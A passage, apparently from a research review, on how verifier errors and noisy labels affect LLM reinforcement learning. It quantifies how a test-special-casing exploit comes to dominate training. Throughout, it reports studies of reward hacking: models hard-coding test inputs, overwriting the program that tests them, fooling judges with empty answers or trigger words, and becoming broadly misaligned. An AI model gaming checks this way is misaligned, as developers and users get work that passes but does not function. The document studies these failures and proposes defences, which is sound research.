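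*PLC-DPO* (2026) allows for ties as well as reversals. Its win rate against ordinary DPO trained on the same data rose from 58.3% to 68.5% as the share of artificial ties increased from zero to 30%. But its tie score is a poor guide to whether a particular pair is tied. When a tied pair was compared with a clean one, the tied pair had the higher score only about 62% of the time, against 50% by chance.

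Methods designed to tolerate wrong labels can do worse when the labels are good. The method in *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) generally did worse than the methods it was compared with when there was little noise and better when there was a lot. Errors that follow a pattern are harder to handle than random ones. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), when labels were reversed to favour shorter answers, an established robust method, Dr. DPO, did worse than ordinary DPO once at least 20% of the labels were wrong.

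### Discarding near-ties

The simplest response is to discard close comparisons. Suppose the program runs eight rollouts of each action and keeps a comparison only if one action has at least four more passes than the other. For X and Y, this discards 90% of comparisons, and 15% of those it keeps still favour the wrong action. For A and B, it keeps a comparison that favours the better action about 80% of the time.

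Discarding near-ties reduces accuracy only slightly, because the choice between them has little effect on the pass rate. The main drawbacks are the compute used by the 16 rollouts and the clear comparisons that the rule discards by accident. The rule is usually the best default when checks take little compute and there are plenty of tasks. If tasks are scarce, soft labels that reflect both the size of the difference and the number of rollouts make better use of the data.

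### When a model should stay undecided

If one action is truly better, even slightly, and the checker measures everything that matters, always taking that action gives the highest pass rate. But if the evidence doesn't show which action is better, training the model to take one of them 98% of the time gains little on average and leaves few chances to discover that the other is better.

When people disagree about which answer is better, the goal may be a mixture of answers. If 60% of programmers prefer a short patch and 40% a longer rewrite, a model that always writes short patches never gives the 40% what they prefer. It would often be better for the model to ask the user which one they want.

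Some tasks require randomness. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who always makes the same move is easy to beat, so each move should have a probability of one third. *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* (2026) reports that language models have difficulty choosing randomly in the correct proportions, even when they have those proportions. Training that favors none of the moves therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will play them in the right proportions.

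A model should also stay undecided when its answer is a probability, such as the chance that a repair will work. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-4B to predict whether disrupting a gene would have a strong effect on cells. The reward was the logarithm of the probability the model gave to the observed result. This reward is highest on average when the model reports the true probability. Under GRPO, the predictions still moved towards the extremes. The average gap between predicted and actual frequencies was 0.29, compared with 0.04 or less under PPO and two other methods.

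The cause was GRPO's division by the standard deviation. When most of a group's predictions are above 50% and the event doesn't happen, the rewards are widely spread, because the logarithm penalizes overconfident predictions heavily. Dividing by that spread shrinks the penalty. When the event does happen, the rewards are close together, and the same division enlarges the bonus for confidence. Removing the division reduced the gap to 0.04 and left accuracy about the same, at 68% compared with 67%.

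## Spurious successes: how wrong or lucky answers get marked as good

More rollouts give a better estimate of how often the checker accepts an action, but they can't show whether those acceptances are correct. A thousand rollouts of action C would put its estimated pass rate very close to 90%, but every pass would be a spurious success, because C exploits the check without repairing the faulty function.

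### Which successes are spurious

Almost anyone would call it a spurious success when code passes a weak test suite but fails in ordinary use. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, give the example of a function that should return the positive numbers in a list. One model's version also cut off everything after the decimal point, and it passed because the tests contained only whole numbers. But some task descriptions don't say what the code should do with an empty list, so a solution that fails a stricter test may still be a fair reading of the instructions.

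A right answer reached by invalid reasoning is harder to classify, because its status depends on what the designer of the training meant to reward. If the designer wanted only a right answer, it counts as a success. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, a synthesis of 58 studies on checker errors in reinforcement learning, point out that it is a false positive if the aim was valid reasoning. Treating it as a false positive usually makes more sense for training, because training reinforces the steps as well as the answer, and a bad step that worked once will often fail on other problems.

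In *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had people read solutions with correct final answers. The readers found skipped steps, misused theorems, miscalculations and misread definitions. In one solution, the model assumed three values of an unknown function without justification and still reached the correct answer. Flawed solutions with correct answers were more common on harder problem sets, and GPT-4o did poorly at spotting them.

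Multiple-choice questions make lucky answers more likely, since a blind guess among four options is right a quarter of the time. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a medical model whose reinforcement learning used only such questions, and reports that the model could choose the right option through illogical or factually wrong reasoning.

An agent can also succeed by taking a gamble. Suppose it deletes a folder without looking inside, and the program turns out not to need the folder. The test passes, but a designer who cares about the risk would not want to reinforce the action. A sound action does not become spurious just because its result also depended on chance. The coding agent's occasional passes after action B are a milder case. The agent does eventually repair the program, so the sums below include these passes as genuine successes, though they are poor evidence for choosing B.

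When a judge grades the answers, whether a success is spurious depends mostly on the designer's aim. A reply that gives in to a patient's demand for antibiotics is a real success if the aim was to satisfy the patient, but a spurious one if it was to give good medical advice. Other passes are spurious whatever the aim. For example, Gupta and Joshi cite work in which judge models approved a response consisting of a single colon.

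### The share of passes that are spurious

Let $p$ be the chance that an attempt is really correct and $f$ the chance that the checker accepts an attempt that is wrong. If the checker accepts every correct attempt, the spurious share of the passes is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{p + f(1-p)}$$

If a checker accepts only 2% of wrong attempts, 2% of the passes are spurious on a task that the model solves half the time, 15% on a task it solves one time in ten, and 66% on a task it solves one time in a hundred. The checker is equally good in all three cases, but on harder tasks it has to reject more wrong attempts for each correct one.

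For a four-option question, $f$ is 0.25 if the model guesses whenever it can't work out the answer. If it can work out the answer one time in ten, 69% of its passes are guesses. For the coding agent, $p$ is 0.21, so the other 0.79 of attempts should fail. The test accepts some of these, amounting to 0.09 of all attempts, so $f$ is about 0.11 and 30% of the passes are spurious.

Rejecting correct attempts also raises the spurious share. If the checker accepts only a fraction $t$ of them, $tp$ replaces $p$ in the denominator. With $f$ at 0.02 and $p$ at 0.1, a checker that misses half the correct attempts raises the share from 15% to 26%. Wrong acceptances are usually more serious, because they end the search and put the accepted attempt into the training data, while a wrong rejection only leads to another try.

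Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, studied how to divide a fixed number of attempts among many problems. Using a related model's past results to direct attempts towards solvable problems raised the share of problems solved in the hardest set from 14% to 27%. The gain persisted when the checker rejected 20% of correct answers, but almost disappeared when it accepted 5% of wrong ones.

### Why retrying collects the worst cases

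On a single task, retrying leaves the spurious share where it was. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after $N$ attempts, when the program picks at random among those the checker accepted:

$$\frac{tp}{s}\,\big(1-(1-s)^N\big), \qquad s = tp + f(1-p)$$

Here $s$ is the chance that the checker accepts an attempt. More attempts bring the bracket closer to 1 but don't change the fraction in front. With $p = 0.01$, $f = 0.02$ and no wrong rejections, that fraction is 0.34, so even a million attempts would produce a correct answer only about a third of the time.

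Across many tasks, retrying does raise the spurious share, because the tasks that remain are harder. With success rates spread evenly from 0 to 1, the expected rate after $n$ failures is still $1/(n+2)$, provided $f$ is the same for every task. Putting it into the formula for the spurious share, the share among passes on the next attempt comes to

$$\frac{f(n+1)}{1+f(n+1)}$$

| Failures so far | Spurious share of passes on the next attempt, with $f$ at 0.02 |
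|---|---|
| 0 | 2% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 8 | 15% |
| 49 | 50% |
| 99 | 67% |

Real task sets can be much worse than this. Stroebl and colleagues found that programming tasks tend to be either easy or hard for a given model. For Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval, they classed 58% of the tasks as easy, with a success rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a success rate of 13%. About a quarter of wrong solutions passed the tests. At those rates, 16% of the passes on the first attempt are spurious, 42% of those on the second and 58% of those on the third. The share rises because nearly all the tasks that remain by the third attempt are hard.

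Exploits make the problem worse because their pass rate need not fall as the task gets harder. Suppose the coding agent faced a bug ten times as hard to repair, so that A passed 7% of the time and B 1%. Special-casing the test's inputs would be no harder than before, so C would still pass 90% of the time. The spurious share of the passes would rise from 30% to 81%. A method that resamples tasks the model has already failed draws its data from hard tasks like this one.

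Stroebl and colleagues tested the effect on real programs written for HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of simple programming tasks. They accepted programs that passed the original tests, then used much larger test suites to judge whether those programs were correct. Weaker models had a larger share of wrong programs among their passes. For several models the share was so high that unlimited retries could not have matched a single attempt by GPT-4o. When the penalty for a wrong pass was four times the reward for a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models they plotted, even with no penalty for extra attempts. The share of passes that were wrong rose steeply with the number of attempts for Llama-3.1-70B but only gradually for the Code Llama models, a difference the researchers could not explain.

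Some programs that fail a larger test suite are correct, so these shares may be somewhat too high. In one set of training runs, 2,821 rewarded programs passed MBPP's original tests but failed the additional ones. Zhang (2026) examined all of them in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* and found real bugs in about 48%. Stroebl and colleagues removed some tasks with visibly faulty tests, which should reduce the error in their figures.

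The same pattern appears in mathematics. When Wang and colleagues counted only solutions with sound reasoning, pass@k fell much more than the accuracy of a single solution chosen by a reward model did. One lucky attempt is enough for a problem to count towards pass@k.

Iyengar later measured $f$, the share of wrong programs that pass the tests, for 17 models on HumanEval and found that it rises with ability, from 1.5% for the small model Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o. A likely reason is that a strong model's wrong programs are nearly right, and so fail fewer tests. The rise is compatible with Stroebl and colleagues' finding, because they measured the share of passes that are wrong, and strong models produce few wrong attempts. If the weak model solves a task 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then at those values of $f$, 12% of the weak model's passes are spurious, compared with 3% of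 the strong model's. Because $f$ rises with ability, a value measured on the starting model can be too low for the trained one.

### Random and persistent errors

Gupta and Joshi distinguish random checker errors, which depend only on whether the attempt is correct, from systematic ones, which depend on something else about the attempt, such as its format or a particular word.

Random errors blur the comparison between two actions without reversing it. Let $m$ be the chance that the checker rejects a correct attempt. An action that truly succeeds at rate $p$ then has a measured pass rate of

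$$f + (1 - f - m)\,p$$

This rises with $p$ as long as $f + m < 1$, so with enough rollouts the better action scores higher. If the coding agent's test made random errors 10% of the time in each direction, A would pass 66% of the time, B 18% and C 10%, which correctly puts C last. The actual test accepts C 90% of the time because its error depends on what C does.

Luck in multiple-choice questions also averages out to some extent when a method compares success rates over many rollouts. With four options, a guess passes about a quarter of the time, so sound reasoning that passes more often will still score higher. A method that keeps one passing solution per question doesn't compare success rates, so it can keep a lucky guess.

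A test suite's errors are mostly persistent. As Zhang stresses, a wrong program that passes the tests once will pass them on every rollout and in every later round of training. Sampling more only makes the program look more reliable. Persistence also makes these errors predictable. Before training, Zhang drew 16 solutions per task from the base model and counted those that passed the original tests but failed the additional ones. The counts predicted where training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80.

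A panel of judges falls between these two cases, because a majority vote removes only the errors that the judges don't share. Iyengar measured this with eight judge models and answers by Llama-3.1-70B. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. A majority of nine verdicts, each from a judge drawn at random, accepted 53% of wrong answers and 96% of correct ones, compared with 51% and 93% for a single verdict. Final accuracy barely changed. On the science questions of GPQA, the judges' errors overlapped less. The majority of nine accepted a quarter fewer wrong answers than a single verdict did, and with 64 samples per question the share of correct final answers rose by 4.8 points.

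Adding judges can be worthwhile, but the only way to find out is to test them on labelled answers. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading judges were equivalent to about two independent votes.

### How often real checkers accept wrong work

The type of error depends on the checker. According to Gupta and Joshi, rule-based answer keys in mathematics almost never accept a wrong final answer, but they reject 7% to 14% of correct ones, often because of formatting or notation. Test suites tend to err the other way, accepting incorrect programs because they don't test for every possible bug.

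Judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers, though there are exceptions. In one study, a judge model accepted 34% of wrong answers on MATH-500 and rejected 16% of correct ones. If a model solves a problem one time in ten, 78% of the solutions such a judge accepted would be wrong. One exception was a reward model that accepted only 2% of wrong answers but rejected 39% of correct ones. On the same problem, 23% of the solutions it accepted would be wrong.

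The coding agent's action C has close counterparts in real software tasks. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked a model to write patches that would pass a task's tests without solving the problem. Rajan ran each passing patch alongside the reference solution and counted the task as hackable if the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 hacked 11 of 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified (22.4%), and the stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 averaged 57.8% over three runs. In R2E-Gym, a collection of training tasks, Sonnet 4 could hack between 2 and 4 of 16.

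These rates depend heavily on the attacker and on what counts as wrong. The attackers saw part of the reference solution, which a model in training would not see. Without it, Sonnet 5.5 succeeded on 32.0% of the tasks. Not every difference in behaviour is an error, and if only differences on inputs mentioned in the task description count, the rates fall to 8.2% for Sonnet 4 and 21.8% for Sonnet 5.5. An earlier version of the audit reported a rate of 28.6% for Sonnet 4, but on three of the tasks the supposed exploits turned out to be the correct fix.

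An attack rate measures how often the tests can be cheated, and a model that nobody has asked to cheat will do so less often. Rajan therefore also examined 873 attempts from the data used to train the coding model SWE-agent-LM-32B, all of which had passed their tests with patches worded differently from the reference. Claude Opus 5.5 judged 6.9% of them to be wrong fixes, and two other ways of combining the model reviews gave 6.4% and 10.5%. No person labelled these cases. In a newer dataset, Nvidia's Open-SWE-Traces, the rate was 2.3% of 384 attempts.

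Some of the wrong fixes in SWE-agent-LM-32B's data use the same trick as action C. One patch skips the faulty step only for the exact path the test checks. Another detects the random numbers the test generates and returns answers from a prewritten table. The filter that selected this data, like the one in most resampling methods, kept any attempt that passed the tests.

### How action C takes over

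The coding agent's numbers show how quickly such an action can spread. Take rejection-sampling fine-tuning first, which imitates every rollout that passes. Ideally, each action's new probability equals its share of the passes. C accounts for 0.09 of the 0.30, so it goes from 10% to 30% in one round. Repeating the procedure with fresh rollouts gives:

| Round | A | B | C | Test passes | Real fixes |
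|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20% | 70% | 10% | 30% | 21% |
| 1 | 47% | 23% | 30% | 62% | 35% |
| 2 | 53% | 4% | 44% | 76% | 37% |
| 3 | 48% | 0.5% | 51% | 80% | 34% |
| 4 | 42% | 0.1% | 58% | 82% | 30% |
| 10 | 14% | 0% | 86% | 87% | 10% |

The first two rounds help, because A and C both gain at B's expense. Once B has almost gone, C can only gain further at A's expense. Each round multiplies the odds of C over A by 9/7, the ratio of their pass rates, and C overtakes A in the third round. From then on, the pass rate keeps rising while real repairs become rarer. After ten rounds, the agent passes the test almost three times as often, but fixes the program half as often, as it did at the start.

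Training on pairs speeds this up. If the program again keeps only pairs in which exactly one side passes, C beats A with probability 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27 and loses with probability 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.07, so C wins almost four times as often as A. With $\beta$ at 1, one round of ideal DPO training on all such comparisons brings C to 62%, A to 32% and B to 5%. The pass rate rises from 30% to 79%, but the rate of real fixes rises only from 21% to 23%. A second round, with the trained model as the new reference, brings C to 88% and lowers the rate of real fixes to 8%. Setting $\beta$ to 0.5 gives the same result in one round.

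A small batch may contain no example of the better action. In a batch of eight rollouts, the chance that none ends in a real fix is 0.79⁸, or 15%, and the chance that none passes is 0.70⁸, or 6%. So in about 9% of batches, at least one rollout passes but every pass comes from C. Any preference pair from such a batch has C on the chosen side, and the batch's pass-or-fail results look like those of a batch in which the agent repaired the function.

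## What reinforcing spurious successes does, and what reduces the harm

Given the coding agent's numbers, training that rewards action C gradually replaces real repairs with special-cased ones. In experiments on real models, rewarding spurious successes caused anything from no measurable harm to complete collapse.

### Bad steps inside correct solutions

Setlur and colleagues tested the effect of training a model on correct solutions that contain bad steps. They fine-tuned a model on solutions by larger models, then sampled "spurious steps" from it, meaning steps after which it usually reached a wrong answer. They inserted these steps into the model's own correct solutions. Every solution still ended with the right answer, so checking final answers would not have filtered any out. A model trained on these solutions did worse than the original fine-tuned model, and it often produced more of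 the spurious steps.

Models also write such steps unprompted. In one problem, Betty has half the money for a $100 wallet and her family gives her $45 more. The model's solution needlessly doubles 100 to get 200, ignores the result, and still correctly concludes that she needs another $5. Imitation training raises the probability of each valid step given everything before it, including the bad step. The model can therefore learn to treat the bad step as part of what leads to the answer, and on another problem it may write a similar step and not recover.

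This could explain why adding correct solutions eventually stopped helping. Setlur and colleagues kept the problems fixed and increased the number of the model's own correct solutions from 10,000 to 50,000. Accuracy levelled off, and on GSM8K it got worse.

### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Zhang ran a preregistered experiment (with the main analysis fixed in advance) on tests that people already use for training. Zhang trained ten copies of Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B on 250 MBPP tasks, each for 400 steps of GRPO. For five of them, the reward came from MBPP's original tests, about three per task. For the other five, it came from a larger suite with about 105 per task. Zhang then used the larger suite to test all ten models on 292 new tasks.

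The weak tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the two groups differed by only 0.20 points on new tasks (90% confidence interval −0.42 to 0.74). The gap was this small even though 47.57% of the rewarded programs that failed the larger suite had real bugs.

The experiment does not rule out some harm. The upper limit of Zhang's estimate is a loss of 0.75 points, which would be about a third of the benefit, since training improved results on new tasks by only about two points in total.

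Spurious successes did not become more common, either. They made up about 15% of rewarded programs both early and late in training. Their share also did not detectably rise in 800-step runs with two other small models, although a modest rise in one of them could easily have gone undetected. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded mistakes the models already made and did not teach new ones. Among programs that the weak tests accepted, untrained models produced the same wrong output at least as often as trained models did for 9 of 11 recurring errors.

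### An error that pays on every problem

A weak test suite accepts particular wrong programs on particular tasks. Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied errors that a model can use on every problem. They trained OLMo3-7B and Qwen3-1.7B-Base on sums such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, built one kind of error at a time into the checker, and tracked the models' true accuracy:

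| The checker's error | Effect on true accuracy |
|---|---|
| Moderate random errors | Rises more slowly, ends about the same |
| Rejects correct answers that use a common format | Rises more slowly, ends about the same |
| Accepts wrong answers close to the right one | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | Stops rising early |
| Accepts any answer containing "python" | Falls to nearly zero |

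Gupta and Joshi give the final figures as 85.6% with a correct checker, 64.3% with the "Certainly" error and 0.6% with the "python" error.

A low error rate at the start gives little protection. Suppose 1% of a model's answers contain an accepted word and all of those pass, while 20% of the other answers pass. Under rejection-sampling fine-tuning, each round multiplies the odds that an answer contains the word by five, so over five rounds the share of answers containing it grows from 1% to 5%, 20%, 56%, 86% and 97%. When every answer contains the word, every answer passes, so comparing them teaches the model nothing more.

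True accuracy then depends on what else the model writes. The models trained with the "Certainly" error mostly added that word to an ordinary calculation. Those trained with the "python" error wrote a program, made up its output and gave that as the answer.

The direction of a checker's errors can matter more than their frequency. Accuracy could collapse when the checker accepted near misses on only one side of the right answer, but it merely stopped rising when the checker accepted them on both sides and so made more errors. One-sided errors probably do more damage because they reward the model for aiming away from the right answer.

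### A cue that triggers a useless action

Training can also reinforce an action that contributes nothing to a correct answer. In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct a web search tool and a Python interpreter. They trained it on 500 factual questions, which benefit from search, and 500 mathematics problems, which benefit from Python. Every factual question included an irrelevant cue, such as a line that looks like a reference to a web index. After 30 steps of GRPO, they added the same cue to mathematics problems.

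The agent searched the web on 40.1% of GSM8K problems with the web-index cue and on 0.9% of the same problems without it. On DeepMath, a set of harder problems, the rates were 22.6% and 2.7%. GSM8K accuracy was almost the same with the cue (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so checking the final answers would hardly have revealed the extra searches.

Cues suggesting programming did not produce a comparable habit of using Python when placed on the mathematics problems. The agent's accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75% during training, while its accuracy on mathematics barely changed. Yang and colleagues infer that the agent associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well. The cue also has to suggest the tool, since programming cues on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points.

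The effect of another cue, an instruction to put the answer between tags, depended on how strong the association was. The cue raised searching on DeepMath by 11.7 points when 80% of the training examples with it were factual questions, but had no effect at 70%. Each condition had only one training run, so the exact threshold is uncertain.

### Why the results differ

The errors in these experiments differ most in how widely a model can reuse them. The wrong programs in Zhang's study had little in common. On the task that produced the most persistent errors, all 55 programs with real bugs were different, so making one of them more likely teaches the model almost nothing about the next task. By contrast, writing "python" is rewarded on every sum, and searching whenever the cue appears is rewarded on every factual question. Action C is also widely reusable, because an agent that can see a test's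 inputs can special-case them on any task.

The model must also produce the rewarded behaviour often enough for training to reinforce it. Gupta and Joshi report that in Egashira and colleagues' experiments, the damage grew with the product of how much a trigger raised the chance of a pass and how often the model produced that trigger before training. The model did not exploit a trigger that the checker accepted only half the time.

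A few bad examples in the training data can make it easier for a model to discover cheating. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which models could overwrite the program that tested them. Two of eight learned to do so through reinforcement learning alone, and their real performance stalled. In another version, six models first learned from worked examples, 1.2% of which contained cheating. Two of the six began cheating within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real performance collapsed. Resampled data can contain cheating at similar rates whenever the test itself is the only filter.

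Model size and training length do not fully explain the differences. The search habit formed in 30 steps, while Zhang's models showed no growth in 800. Egashira and colleagues saw performance collapse in a 1.7-billion-parameter model, close in size to Zhang's. But longer training gives a model more chances to discover an exploit. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, models took between 68 and 478 steps to exploit six of the eight biases planted in a judge, and never exploited the other two. Larger models can also carry out exploits that smaller ones cannot. Zhang's result is therefore reassuring about small models, short programs and errors with no common pattern, but it provides little evidence about a capable agent that has discovered action C.

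### Improvement from random rewards

A rising test score doesn't prove that the checker was right, because some models improve even when the rewards are random. Gupta and Joshi summarise the best-known case, in which random rewards raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500 by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on the 2025 AIME.

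One explanation is that GRPO's limit on the size of each step favours behaviour the model already tends towards, in this case code-style reasoning. Another is that the model had seen the test during its original training. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Leaked test problems cannot be the whole explanation, because Mao, Yu and colleagues found similar gains on newly generated problems (*Probe with Participation Trophies*, 2026). In 16 paired runs, they trained two versions of OLMo-2-7B on the same rollouts with the same coin-toss rewards. One version came from the end of general pretraining, and the other from shortly after the model moved on to more selective, task-focused text. With rollouts by the later version, the earlier version gained 2.9 points on average and the later one 13.7.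 With rollouts by the earlier version, they gained 0.6 and 4.5 points respectively.

Mao and colleagues conclude that random rewards can bring out ability that a model has but does not yet use reliably. But the individual runs behind the averages differed widely. In the last of those four cases, one run rose from 13.5% to 80.0%, which accounts for almost all of the average gain. The other 15 runs gained less than half a percentage point on average.

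Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting a control run with random rewards next to the main run, along with results on tests newer than the model. The control can double the cost of an experiment, but without it nobody can tell how much of an improvement came from the checker's verdicts.

### Effects beyond the task

Zhang cites MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found that a model that learns to exploit its rewards can become broadly misaligned, meaning that it also acts against its developers' intentions in other situations. The effect seems to depend on whether the behaviour is recognisable as cheating. The wrong programs in Zhang's study look like honest attempts, so they may not carry this risk, although Zhang did not test for it. Special-casing a test's inputs is much closer to deliberate cheating. A low rate of visible cheating is only partly reassuring. In another experiment Zhang cites,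 correct rewards reduced cheating to 3% of cases, but the underlying capability remained.

Even perfectly labelled training data can make a model cheat more. In *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025), Azarbal and two co-authors had GPT-4o-mini solve coding problems under a prompt that encouraged it to special-case the tests. They kept only solutions that did not do so, removed the encouragement from the prompt, and trained on the resulting 146 solutions. The trained model special-cased the tests more often.

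Although the final code in those solutions was honest, the model mentioned a test case in half of the reasoning traces and stated an intention to pass the tests in 32%. Training reinforced this reasoning along with the honest code, which is a plausible explanation for the result. The decisive experiment would be to train on the solutions without the reasoning, which Azarbal agreed would be valuable.

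Azarbal checked many of the solutions by hand, removed two or three special-cased ones that the judge model had missed, and saw the same effect in a multiple-choice version that needed no judge. The effect depends on the starting model. The same data made GPT-4o cheat more, but made GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already cheated often, cheat less. In every model, removing the encouragement led to more cheating than standard training did.

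The prompt changes in the same way when a model retries with a hint or remark and is then trained without it. A hint about the mathematics is probably harmless, but an instruction to make the test pass by any means may leave traces in the reasoning that filtering by outcome cannot remove. Azarbal and colleagues also propose using the effect in reverse, by sampling answers under a prompt that discourages cheating and then training on them under a more permissive one.

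### Why a remedy needs outside information

Studying the training data alone will not reveal which successes are spurious. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) proves this for any monitor that uses only the prompts, answers, verdicts and quantities computed from them. The same agent could pass the same test by special-casing, whether that is what the user wanted or a trick. Training produces the same record in both cases, so no analysis of the record can tell them apart. A remedy has to add information, such as new test inputs, a judge's knowledge of the task or the consequences of an action.

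### Stronger tests

New test inputs are the most direct remedy for action C, and they don't need to catch it every time. C displaces A because C passes 90% of the time and A passes 70%. If the new inputs catch half of the C answers that used to pass, C's pass rate falls to 45%. Each round of rejection-sampling fine-tuning then multiplies the odds of C over A by 0.64 instead of 1.29, so C becomes rarer.

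In Zhang's experiment, the larger test suite removed the inflation in the training reward but brought almost no measurable gain in ability. Better tests are still worthwhile there because they make the reported progress accurate, although they also reject some correct programs.

Repairing tests can be cheap, but someone has to check the repairs. Gupta and Joshi report that an automated loop in Rajan's audit repaired 9 of 11 exploitable software tasks for $3.60. However, 61.9% of the repair tests that a language model wrote wrongly rejected the reference solution. In another study, tightening the graders for tool-using agents reduced exploits from 6.5% to 0.8% without lowering success on the tasks.

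When a trusted check takes too many resources to run on every step, training can use it at intervals. According to Gupta and Joshi, Egashira and colleagues found that with a correct checker on every tenth step, training that would have plateaued was only delayed. Preventing collapse required the correct checker on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

More tests do not help when the model reaches a right answer through invalid reasoning, or when a risky action, such as deleting a folder without looking inside, happens to work.

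### Auditing tasks before training

Running stronger tests during training is unnecessary if most of the errors are in a few tasks that can be found beforehand. Zhang checked 16 programs per task from the untrained model and flagged 77 of the 250 tasks. During training, spurious successes made up 45.9% of rewarded programs on the flagged tasks and 2.1% on the others. Repairing the tests of the 18 worst tasks would remove about half of all spurious successes.

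The audit requires generating 4,000 programs but no training. It also needs a second, stronger check for comparison, and it misses rare errors. If 2% of the model's programs exploit a gap in the tests, a set of 16 samples will include none of them 72% of the time. Training later exposed gaps in 74 tasks that had passed the audit. Auditing the untrained model also can't find exploits that first appear during training, so the audit is worth repeating on later versions.

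### Scoring steps with fresh rollouts

Fresh rollouts can reveal bad steps in solutions that later recovered and reached the correct answer. In Setlur and colleagues' experiment with inserted spurious steps, per-step DPO improved accuracy by more than 6% over the model that had learned those steps. Rollouts also reveal lucky guesses, because these succeed again only about as often as expected by chance.

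The method requires several rollouts for every step of every solution, and it fails if the model has learned to recover from the bad step on its training problems. Fresh rollouts from that step then pass, so training reinforces the step and its score rises further, which Setlur and colleagues call a "downward spiral". They recommend starting from a lightly trained model and scoring steps by the best of five completions.

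Fresh rollouts make the problem worse with action C. They pass 90% of the time after C, so this method ranks C as the best available step.

An exact check of each step, where one exists, would avoid this. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (2026), models had to explain a decision by naming the features it depended on. Two training runs with an exact reward for the explanation raised its average score from 0.731 to 0.871. A reward for the outcome alone gave no learning signal in 137 of 150 training steps, and the score drifted down to 0.714. A weaker check tested only whether the named features were enough to determine the decision. The model learned to pad its explanations, in one case naming eight features when three determined the decision.

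### Judging decisions as well as outcomes

A judge can assess an action regardless of whether the attempt succeeded. Yang and colleagues had a small model, GPT-5 Nano, decide whether each tool call was necessary for the question, and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for each unnecessary one. The cue then raised searching on mathematics problems by no more than 0.3 points, with no clear loss of accuracy. The method required one judge call for every tool call. The tests used only mathematics problems, where never searching is a good policy, so they don't show whether the agent still searched when it needed to.

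Another option that needs no judge is to compare outcomes by decision. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) addresses the opposite problem, in which GRPO penalises sound tool calls because the attempts containing them later failed. For each question, its method compares the average reward of attempts that used a tool with the average for attempts that answered directly. It shrinks the difference if either group is small, then uses it to adjust the credit for the decision. Together with two other changes, this raised average accuracy on six reasoning tests by 4.61 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 3.61 points for Qwen2.5-3B. But the comparison would not discourage a useless search that leaves the answer unchanged, because both averages would be the same. It would also favour action C, which has the highest average reward.

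A judge that reads the code could recognise action C, but subtle errors are harder to detect. Zhang asked two strong models to pick out the wrong programs among those that had passed weak tests. When shown one wrong and one correct program written by a model with 1.5 billion parameters, DeepSeek-V4-Pro rated the wrong one as more suspect about 89% of the time and MiMo-v2.5-Pro about 79%. On programs they had written themselves, these figures fell to 62% and 64%, where guessing would give 50%. They did no better on each other's programs, so strong models' mistakes are probably harder to spot. The two sets of programs also differ in other ways, which may explain part of the drop.

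During training, a model can also learn to exploit the judge. Gupta and Joshi describe a model that learned to get approval with empty answers and similar tricks. Fine-tuning the judge on those tricks prevented all eight collapses, but a new search found other tricks that the fine-tuned judge accepted 9% to 31% of the time.

In another experiment they summarise, researchers reduced the credit for rollouts in which the model's internal activity showed strong signs of cheating. The rate of cheating fell from 99.9% to 24.9%, and the share of programming problems solved properly rose from 1.2% to 12.0%. The method requires access to the model's internals and examples of the cheating to look for.

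### Rating after the consequences are known

People often rate advice before they know how it turned out, which rewards answers that raise false hopes. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) delays the rating until the evaluator has seen a simulation of what happens next. In the main experiment, an assistant helps a customer choose one of three products or none. The assistant can see every feature, but the customer depends on what the assistant reveals. A larger model, Llama-3.1-70B, plays the customer, simulates the purchase and compares pairs of conversations. Its preferences become the training data.

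Liang and colleagues measured how well each choice served the customer. A product that lacked what the customer needed scored −1, and buying nothing scored 0. A suitable product's score was the lowest price among suitable products divided by the price paid.

When ratings came straight after the conversation, satisfaction rose during training while this score fell below zero. In one example, the assistant falsely claimed that two televisions had 8K resolution. When ratings came after the simulated purchase, satisfaction and the score both rose, and the assistant correctly said that none of the products did. The improvement appeared with both DPO and reinforcement learning, and a study with human participants also found better choices and higher satisfaction.

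The simulation doesn't have to be perfect for this to help. It runs independently of the assistant's claims, so exaggerating a product's qualities does not make the simulated product better. The method requires simulating one additional outcome for each conversation.

The rating still reflects only what the customer finds out. A customer who saw every relevant fact rated conversations in line with the true value of the choice, while one who saw only some of the facts rated them less accurately. Consequences can also mislead the person giving the rating. A cold clears up on its own, so a patient who insisted on antibiotics may credit them with the recovery and rate the sycophantic reply highly even in hindsight. A reckless action that happened to work also gets a good rating, because the outcome was good.

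### Correcting for known error rates

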